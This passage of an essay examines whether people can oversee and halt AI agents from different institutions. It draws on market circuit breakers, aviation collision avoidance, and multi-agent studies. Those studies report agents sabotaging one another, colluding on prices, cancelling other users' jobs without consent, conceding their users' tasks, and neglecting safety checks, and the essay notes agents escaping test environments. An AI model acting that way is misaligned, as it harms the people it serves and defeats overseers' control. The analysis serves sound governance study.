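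The bail comparison also depends on having an outcome to measure. A defendant either returns to court or doesn't, but no later event shows whether an official was right to accept a claimant's excuse for missing an appointment. The argument depends heavily on the system being "well-tested", too, because a prejudiced official harms the people in her own caseload, while a bad rule in a national system reached 433,000 Australians. The government could also have used that centralisation to correct every case at once.

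Green and the defenders of algorithms would both test a system before relying on it, and neither trusts a reviewer merely because an agency has appointed one. They differ mainly over which side should have to prove its case, and the answer should depend on how much harm the system could do. An agency can reasonably try out software that sorts routine renewals and fix it as it goes, but it shouldn't experiment that way with software that cuts people off from the money they live on.

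### The moral crumple zone

Ineffective review can still be useful to an institution because it provides someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest to a failure absorbs the blame, even though she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

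One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in confusing circumstances.

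*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that people who oversee AI can be made responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do it. A caseworker with 38 seconds for each file is in that position. If she approves a bad decision, the agency can truthfully say that a trained official checked it, and she may have signed a statement saying so.

A reviewer's signature wouldn't satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control unless the reviewer understood how the system might fail. Australia's Robodebt scheme had few reviewers who could be blamed, which may have made it easier for the royal commission to trace responsibility to ministers and senior officials.

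The three duty officers in the power shortage would be much easier to blame. They were watching when the care home lost its supply and had the authority to step in. Six institutions could cite that authority afterwards, although the officers couldn't have kept up with the agreements as the agents made them.

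## Can people slow or stop coordination between machines?

Three duty officers can't read every agreement when agents make more than one a second, but they might do some good if they could stop the agents for ten minutes. Regulators have faced this problem in financial markets and aviation, where machines belonging to separate organisations react to one another faster than people can follow. They have had to decide when to interrupt the machines and when to leave them alone.

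Most of this software follows fixed rules and does a narrow job. The analogy is therefore fairly useful for understanding the mechanics of stopping, but less useful for AI agents that might find ways around a stop.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. Two US regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their full account to 30 September. The full account gives roughly this sequence, in New York time:

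- At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. The program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
- High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, but together they ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.
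- At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-Mini trades, paused the contract for five seconds. The price had fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.
- At 2:45:33 trading resumed. The price steadied and soon began to rise.
- Many firms that traded individual shares had meanwhile switched off their systems, leaving very few buyers. By 3 p.m. there had been more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

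CME Group (2010) said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, "ultimately leading to the market rally". The exchange had an obvious interest in saying so, and one afternoon can't show what would have happened without the pause. But the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, after prices had started rising, so the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping. The pause seems to have interrupted the feedback loop in which the machines' trades were speeding one another up.

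Nobody could have worked out what was happening during CME's five-second trading pause in the 2010 Flash Crash. People controlled the pause through CME's earlier decision to build it. An advisory committee to the SEC and CFTC thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The pause also covered only one market, and some of the worst trades in individual shares came after it. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash*. For example, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges kept trading them.

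Working out who was responsible took far longer than stopping the fall. The regulators had data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day, but their report did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. In 2015 American authorities charged him with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said these orders had contributed to the crash.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

Regulators responded by making halts apply on every exchange. From June 2010, a sharp move in a share's price paused trading in that share for five minutes. The pause came only after a trade at the extreme price, so a single mistaken trade could set it off. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the replacement, which started in 2013 and prevents trades at extreme prices.

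If a share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes and has a 5 per cent band, exchanges won't execute a trade below $95 or above $105. If the price doesn't move back from the edge of the band within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Cheaper and less widely held shares have wider bands.

The band moves with the average, so it catches sudden falls but not steady ones. A share that lost $1 a minute could drop from $100 to $80 in 20 minutes without a pause. Market-wide halts catch some of these steady falls. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. American markets halted at the first threshold on four days in March 2020.

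Limiting the size of each electricity agreement would have the same weakness as the bands, which is another reason to limit each user's total loss.

### 24 August 2015

Heavy selling over worries about China's economy severely tested the bands on 24 August 2015. The trouble was worst in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line by comparing it with the prices of the shares it holds, but many of those prices were missing that morning. Five minutes after trading began, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC staff findings in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

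The bands halted trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* attributes 1,058 of the halts to 327 exchange-traded products. A study in the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that the bands halted 90 of the 462 funds it examined, including 50 that were halted more than four times and one that was halted 11 times. At five minutes per halt, a rule meant to provide a short pause stopped trading in that last fund for 55 minutes.

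Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the halts followed a surge in trading and a shortage of willing buyers and sellers, so they were not simply false alarms. But a halt can't supply missing information, and trading often resumed before the problem had gone away. On one exchange, limits on the reopening price also slowed recovery in funds that had fallen too far, as The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* explains.

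The market-wide halt, which might have given everybody time to catch up, never happened. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 7.8 per cent, but the halt rule used the official index, which fell by only 5.2 per cent. The index still included Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not yet started trading on the New York exchange. The rule worked as written, but it used prices that were three days old. The Minab strike also relied on an outdated record, though in that case people had time to check it.

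The exchanges then changed how trading restarts. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading a share if the exchange that listed it had not done so after ten minutes. Under the change in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), they must wait for the listing exchange to reopen trading unless it reports a technical failure. After such a failure, they may restart after at least ten minutes, with price bands three times as wide for the first 30 seconds.

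Halts can also encourage the behaviour they are supposed to interrupt. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers on 4 January 2016. They shut its markets that day and again on 7 January, after which the regulator suspended them. Many observers thought that investors had hurried to sell before trading stopped. AI agents that knew a pause was coming might likewise rush to complete their agreements.

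More capable trading software could make this worse. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might all react to market stress in the same way. It also warned that a model could learn that such stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The previous autumn, the International Monetary Fund had advised authorities to consider whether AI trading called for new or modified circuit breakers. A trading halt designed for software that only reacts to prices may not suit an agent that can anticipate the halt and profit from it.

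### Knight Capital could not stop its own system

Exchange halts limit what happens to a market, but each firm still needs to stop its own software. Knight Capital, an American broker, failed to stop its software on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician missed one server. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the code that stopped this function once an order was complete. When the market opened, new orders activated the old function, which kept trading after those orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the system made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

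Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched an unusually large position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no automatic alerts and could not block orders. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

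Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it misbehaved, so its technicians tried to repair it while it traded. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This would have been reasonable if the new code was to blame, but it spread the fault by making those servers run the old function too. Disconnecting the system first would not have required a diagnosis.

The SEC announced in 2013 that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty for inadequate safeguards (SEC, 2013). Knight's managers were on the loop in the ordinary sense, since they could see trouble developing and owned the machines. But they had not decided beforehand how large an unexplained loss would justify disconnecting the machines.

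A duty officer watching the six agents would be in a worse position, because she might hesitate to stop an arrangement that was keeping a hospital supplied, and she could be blamed for the consequences. A written rule requiring her to stop it at a certain threshold would make the decision easier to make and to defend.

### How two aircraft agree

Aircraft can't pause in mid-air, so when two are about to collide, the only safe response is for both to move in compatible directions. Most airliners carry a unit called TCAS II for this purpose. According to the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the United States has required it since 1994 on aircraft with more than 30 passenger seats, and Europe has required it since 2005 on most aircraft with more than 19.

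Each aircraft's collision-avoidance unit uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to estimate, once a second, how soon they might get too close. It first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger continues, it tells them to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The first unit to select a direction sends it to the other over a data link, and the other must select a compatible one. If both select the same direction at once, the unit with the higher identification number switches.

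The tie-breaker is arbitrary, which is an advantage here because the units only have to select different directions in time, without comparing the aircraft's passenger numbers or fuel. The crews then fly the manoeuvres.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with a crew of two were approaching each other at the same altitude over southern Germany. About 43 seconds before they collided, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend.

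The Boeing's pilots followed their unit's instruction to descend. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that the unit's instruction was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the units' instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. The timings and cockpit exchange come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators.

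The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend while the Boeing's crew followed its onboard collision-avoidance unit, which also told it to descend. If both crews had followed their units, the Tupolev would have climbed and the aircraft would probably have stayed apart. They would probably also have stayed apart if only the Tupolev had descended, as the controller intended, because it would have passed below the Boeing.

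Some proposals would give each institution its own human override. An official could then cancel an agreement for good reasons after other agents had already acted on the assumption that it would stand. For example, if a hospital trust withdrew an offer of backup power after a utility's agent had cut another supplier, a ward could be left with neither source.

The danger of a controller and a collision-avoidance unit giving pilots contradictory instructions was already known when the Überlingen collision happened in 2002. Two Japan Airlines planes had narrowly avoided a similar collision the year before. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL was preparing at the time of the Überlingen collision, includes a case of such a contradiction. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that international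 rules on what pilots should do were ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently.

The investigators asked for a rule that pilots must follow the unit whatever the controller says, according to FlightGlobal. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, adopted one in 2003. Under that rule, pilots must follow the unit immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an instruction from the unit, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

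People kept control here by deciding in advance when the machines' instructions should take priority over a human's. The arrangement meets both tests of meaningful human control quite well. Everyone on both aircraft wants to avoid a collision, so the collision-avoidance units don't have to choose between competing reasons, and regulators, manufacturers and airlines have each accepted defined responsibilities. The machines' priority also lasts less than a minute and covers only the aircraft's vertical movement, and controllers direct the flight before and after.

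The system still depends on people doing what they agreed to do. AeroSafety World (2011) warns that slow or reluctant crews can greatly reduce its protection. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a later version that can reverse an instruction if one aircraft moves the wrong way. That would be useful in any system of agents, because one of the parties will eventually break the rule.

According to Code7700's *DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, the Überlingen controller was working two screens while his phones were out of order and a warning system had been switched off without his knowledge. A bereaved father later killed him. The new rule also protects controllers, because they no longer have to outdo a machine in the last half-minute before a collision.

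### What a workable stop needs

Markets and aviation suggest four conditions for interrupting machines that belong to different organisations. There must be a single venue or common technical standard through which an instruction can reach every machine, a measurable trigger for the interruption, a safe state for the machines to stop in, and an authority that can bind all the organisations.

| | American share trading | Collision avoidance | The six bodies in the power shortage |
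|---|---|---|---|
| Venue or standard | Many exchanges, one set of halt rules | One standard for all units | Agents deal with one another directly |
| Trigger | Price | Predicted time to a near miss | Supply moved is easy to measure, harm is not |
| Safe state | No trading for some minutes | None, so the units direct a manoeuvre | A fallback allocation, if somebody has prepared one |
| Authority | SEC | National regulators applying international rules | Only the legislature stands above all six |

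When all trading runs through a single venue, it is easy to stop everyone deliberately, but also by accident. On 28 November 2025, a data-centre problem halted trading at CME (Fortune, 2025). In the first hour after corn futures reopened, their price moved a little more than five times as much as it had in the same hour over the previous ten trading days, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *What Happened When the CME Went Down* (2025). One morning is weak evidence, but it suggests that a restart needs as much planning as a halt.

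The first condition would be the easiest for governments to meet. If a state required its agencies' AI agents to make commitments through one shared exchange, it could refuse new commitments there, much as a stock exchange can halt trading. But if agents could also deal through private channels, they could keep making commitments during the halt, just as shares kept trading and falling in 2010 while futures trading was paused.

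A trigger for stopping a government system is harder to find than one for halting share trading. A share price combines thousands of traders' opinions into one number, but a government's decisions have no price. Officials can count agreements, reversals, complaints or megawatts, but none of these shows whether a claimant has been treated fairly. Even a good measure can be wrong just when it matters, as the August 2015 index was. The safest course would be to use several crude triggers and let a named official stop the system even if none of them has been set off.

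Whether a safe state exists depends on the work. If agents revising benefit payments are stopped, the office can keep paying last month's amounts, and most contract awards can wait a day. Only work that can't wait, such as managing a power shortage or an epidemic, needs a default plan.

A national legislature can give one official the power to stop AI agents across ministries, utilities and hospitals, though it would have to protect courts and independent regulators from a minister who used that power to silence them. When agents act for different countries, no official has authority over all of them.

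### Would rivals agree to slow down?

An exchange that halts alone may lose trades to its competitors, so stock exchanges have much the same reason to avoid halts as the utilities had to drop human approval. Yet the exchanges unanimously approved the 2017 change, which required them to wait for a rival to reopen. They had just been through a morning that embarrassed the whole industry, and because the SEC had authority over them all, each knew that the others would have to wait too.

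Parties can agree to a delay most easily when it applies to all of them equally and somebody can enforce it. They may still argue over details such as the threshold for the delay. A utility with spare power to sell would want a higher threshold than a hospital trust that needs time to check its wards.

Another approach is to make speed less valuable. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges stop matching orders continuously and instead hold auctions at short, regular intervals, perhaps ten times a second. A trader a thousandth of a second faster than the rest would then gain almost nothing. These intervals are far too short for a person to intervene, but institutions could choose longer ones.

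Suppose the region's agents could propose agreements at any time, but the agreements took effect together every ten minutes. At the same rate, each batch would contain about 670 agreements. The officers still couldn't read them all, but before the batch took effect they could check a list of the users who stood to lose most of their supply. The care home would be near the top. An agent could wait for its principal's approval without losing an offer, as long as the approval came within the ten minutes. The grid would still need automatic relays for failures that could not wait for the next batch.

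Such an arrangement is much less likely to work between rival armed forces. No regulator has authority over them, and a delay may lead to deaths rather than the loss of a profitable trade. Each side would also have to know that the other had stopped. Exchanges can check this because trades appear on a public record, but an army can't see whether its enemy's targeting software is idle. Two governments that share a power grid could check more easily, since meters on the cables between them would at least show whether electricity was still flowing.

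## Do AI agents from different institutions keep to what people set?

How often officials would have to stop the agents depends on how agents behave in groups. Each of the six bodies might set sensible limits for its own agent, test it and find that it obeys them. Several research teams have studied what can happen when agents then interact, by putting AI agents together in simulated workplaces, queues and markets.

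### Teams that check less than a single agent

Developers mostly train and test AI models one at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked whether good behaviour carries over when a model works in a team with copies of itself. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching enough of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the agents could not meet both goals.

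Teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents generally wrote software that missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's software did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's software caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 cases, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable models. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An agency therefore can't infer how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its record on a different task.

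Agents in teams tended to finish their own part and leave responsibility for the whole to the others. Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the gap in the news task much less well. Psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, and have seen it in bystanders who don't help because other people are present.

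A group chat didn't consistently close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the software, with a safety specification that the manager wrote for the whole team. The specification alone hardly changed how often agents checked the software, but it seems to have made each of them more cautious.

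*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which agents acted as a consulting firm. Some agents emailed ethical objections to a proposal, but others ignored the objections and then left the objectors off later emails. With a newer Claude model, the gap in ethics between teams and single agents nearly disappeared in two of three settings. OpenAI's models showed no general gap, though one already scored poorly on ethics when working alone.

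These teams had one employer and a shared task, so they were easier to govern than agents from six institutions.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a situation closer to the one between institutions. In 77 scenarios, several users with different goals depended on one limited resource. The study compared a single agent that served all the users with a team of agents, one for each user.

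In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they couldn't. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

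Agents running on OpenAI's and Qwen's models failed by doing too much. They cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so an official who judged agents by total output might choose the ones that override other people.

Separate agents can also do very well when they are given the same instructions. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments, then rebook the people they had moved. With Opus 5, separate agents succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time and a single agent 84.3 per cent. The researchers then gave every separate agent the same three instructions, one of which was to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, and the separate agents' success rate rose to 95.3 per cent.

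A rule in the shared software helped in a third setting, where assistants placed group orders and bookings. One user in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agents then honoured the request in 73 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent when the cases were rerun without the rule. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

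### Agents that all make the same choice

Agents sometimes get in one another's way even when their interests barely conflict. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each to finish on either of two servers. One server could take six jobs and the other could take two. The agents then learned, correctly, that the larger server was working again after a failure. In all 24 trials of one version with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine chose the larger server, so only six jobs finished when eight could have. Any one agent that switched to the smaller server would have been certain to finish its job, instead of having a two-in-three chance.

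All five models in the study left some capacity unused. For two of the models, giving each agent a different number, with no instructions for using it, spread the requests out better. If the region's six bodies all bought their agents from one supplier, the agents might likewise all turn to the same generator as soon as it came back on.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

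Anthropic also tested agents with directly conflicting orders. Three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon began sabotaging one another's work. Most runs with the newest models ended in a truce, including 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest and the losers gave up the task their users had set. A truce is much better than sabotage, but if a minister's agent conceded her policy to another department's agent, she would want to know before the concession took effect.

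### High prices that nobody asked for

Pricing software has the longest record of coordinating in ways that nobody ordered. Economists were studying automated repricing by 1999, and it was widespread on Amazon's marketplace by 2016, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level, and to punish price cuts, without being told to collude. Sceptics replied that such programs needed long, costly training and that competitors could easily exploit them.

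Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted it. They had to infer who used the software from how the stations' prices moved.

Language models can set prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in 42 runs of 300 rounds each. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also software, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Prices still ended up above the competitive level. They were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. When the researchers replaced some agents' notes with a sentence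 about avoiding price wars, those agents charged more. The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with the much newer GPT-5.2.

High prices are less stable when the sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two similar agents, both told to value future profit, charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10 per cent if one agent valued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent if one had less data about its competitor. With three sellers it rose to 36 per cent, but with five it was 3 per cent. But Anthropic reports that groups of three to eight agents colluded even after it removed every direct channel between them, because they could match prices on a public list. Having many sellers is therefore not a dependable safeguard.

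The same model can also behave differently depending on how a firm sets it up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which agents that saw the full history of competitors' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only periodically moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

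Agents can also trade badly without colluding. In a double auction, both buyers and sellers make offers. Experiments since the 1960s have shown that when people trade this way, prices settle close to the level that balances supply and demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated these experiments with AI agents and found that their prices settled less well than people's. An auction design that works for people may therefore not work for agents, so anyone planning to let agents share out electricity by auction would need to test the design with agents.

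### Each agent under control, but not the result

In most of these experiments, each agent could have been under someone's complete control and the result could still have been bad. In an invented example, two agencies' agents share an emergency battery. If both draw from it slowly, it can power one building for 16 hours, or one for each agency for 8 hours. Each agent that draws fast gets a larger share but wastes 3 of the 16 hours.

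| Hours of power | B's agent draws slowly | B's agent draws fast |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent draws slowly | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A's agent draws fast | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B's agent draws slowly, A's agent gets 10 hours of power by drawing fast and 8 by drawing slowly. If B's agent draws fast, A's agent gets 5 hours by drawing fast and 3 by drawing slowly. An agent with orders to secure as much power as possible will draw fast either way. Both agents draw fast, so each agency gets 5 hours instead of the 8 it would have had if both had drawn slowly.

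Agency A can read its agent's log, confirm that the agent followed its orders, and change those orders at any time. But if only Agency A orders restraint, its supply falls from 5 hours to 3. Both agencies must change their orders to get the better result, and neither controls the other's agent. Reid and colleagues describe failures of this kind, which "no single organisation's controls can reach". The law has a similar gap. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act relies on companies disclosing information about their own systems, which doesn't solve the problem of responsibility divided among many parties.

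If the two agents met every night, each could hold back as long as the other did and retaliate if the other stopped. Both agencies would then get their 8 hours. Fish and colleagues found much the same pattern of reward and punishment in their pricing agents, which kept prices high. Restraint helps everyone affected in the battery example, but in a market it helps sellers at their customers' expense. Making agents more cooperative is therefore not a general solution, because two agents can cooperate against someone who has no agent.

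### From simulations to ministries

Agents in government might do better than the simulated agents, which had almost none of the contracts, courts and staff who remember past disputes that real institutions have. They might also do worse, because they would work for years instead of hours, deal with more parties and have real power to spend money or cut off supplies.

The experiments show that a failure can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would. Srinivasan and colleagues chose software tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, and gave the agents incompatible goals. They tested only Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same one. Cost also limits the number of trials. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) ran each condition five times and notes that such small numbers are typical.

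Some of the evidence comes from real incidents rather than simulations. In 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and reached outside systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* examines these incidents.

An agency would be unwise to assume that agents that passed tests separately will be safe together. But nobody could use these results to estimate how many bad agreements the region's agents would make in a winter.

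### Remedies that need an authority above the parties

An institution acting alone can usefully test its agents in groups, put one of them in charge of safety across its own systems, and stop its agent from committing to anything before it has read its messages. It can also avoid buying the same agent as everyone else, but this doesn't always work. Keppo and colleagues found that a larger and a smaller version of one model still kept prices 21 per cent too high, with the smaller one following the larger one's lead.

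Other remedies have to apply to every agent. The clinic's three instructions worked because the researchers could give them to every agent, whoever it served. The two agencies with the battery could do something similar by contract. If each agreed to pay a penalty worth slightly more than two hours of power whenever its agent drew fast, drawing slowly would be the better choice whatever the other agent did. Both agencies would have a reason to sign, since each would get 8 hours instead of 5, but they would need a meter they both trusted and a court to enforce the penalty.

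A contract between the parties won't help if the harm falls on somebody else. Two utilities whose agents keep emergency power expensive have no reason to sign an agreement that makes it cheaper. Customers need a competition authority to step in, as the US Justice Department did with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Keppo and colleagues say that case targeted the sharing of information, and their results suggest that limiting shared data can weaken collusion. Bichler and colleagues' findings imply that an authority would also need to see how each firm set up its agent, and ideally to run the firms' agents together.

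The care home is in the same position as those customers because it lost power and none of the bodies that made the forty agreements did. A legislature that set a limit for all six agents could also require the bodies to test them together before winter.

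## Could institutions take the work back?

If those tests went badly, the six bodies would need another way to get through the winter. They could legally withdraw their agents at any time. But if the people who used to arrange supplies by phone had retired, switching off the agents in a shortage might black out more homes than leaving them on.

The power to withdraw a system matters more as machines speed up. Officials can't review agreements that machines make every second, and an emergency halt gives them only minutes or hours. If the rules are also wrong and nobody can fix them quickly, the only control left is to do the work some other way. Being able to withdraw a system helps an institution even if it never does so, because suppliers and partners have more reason to listen to a customer who could leave.

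Institutions sometimes take work back. By 2006 nearly all Dutch voters used voting machines. That October, campaigners showed that they could tamper with the most common model, and within two years the government had gone back to paper ballots. But counting votes is unusually easy to take back, because elections are rare, volunteers can learn to count in an evening, and no other institution needs the result within seconds.

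### Lost skill

Some of the best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using, for some patients, AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. When they worked without the software, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced.

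The study compared 795 colonoscopies from before the software arrived with 648 from afterwards. The Hospitalist reported that the rate fell at every centre, but by very different amounts. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. Critics also pointed out that the centres were much busier in the second period, so tiredness may explain part of the fall.

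A later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. This is how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
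|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, only the less experienced doctors' improvement with the software was statistically significant. The trial could have missed a small loss of skill, partly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

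Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Skill may therefore return with practice. That would help in a planned withdrawal, but less in an emergency, when people have to take over at once. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that nobody yet knows how large or lasting such losses are.

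Officials could lose more skill than these doctors, who never stopped doing colonoscopies. A negotiator whose AI agent makes every agreement gets no practice, and her successor may never learn the job. People can relearn a skill if somebody has preserved the knowledge. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, amid fears that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. It could resume because astronomers still published the necessary tables. But a utility's knowledge of how to share out electricity by phone may exist only in the memories of former staff.

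### Lost capacity

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time.

Public bodies coped with the outage in different ways. In England it disrupted the appointment and records system that most family doctors used. Practices switched to paper records, handwritten prescriptions and the telephone, and the emergency number kept working. A university hospital in northern Germany cancelled planned operations but kept treating emergencies. In Alaska, where many emergency call centres went down, the state police published alternative numbers to call. The US Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public for the day.

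The manual fallbacks mostly kept urgent work going and let the rest wait, which is reasonable for a day. Longer failures are much harder to manage. After criminals attacked the Irish health service's computers in May 2021, its staff worked partly on paper for weeks, and technicians needed about four months to restore all the servers.

In these outages, people lost records and communications but could still make the decisions. An English doctor with a paper pad still knew which drug to prescribe. If software had been making the decisions, an institution would also have needed enough people to take over. Suppose a benefits office once had 200 officials deciding 1,000 claims a day, and now keeps 20 of them for difficult cases while software decides the rest. With the software off, those 20 can decide 100 claims a day at the old pace, so the backlog grows by 900 a day. It reaches 18,000 after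 20 working days, probably before the office has trained any replacements.

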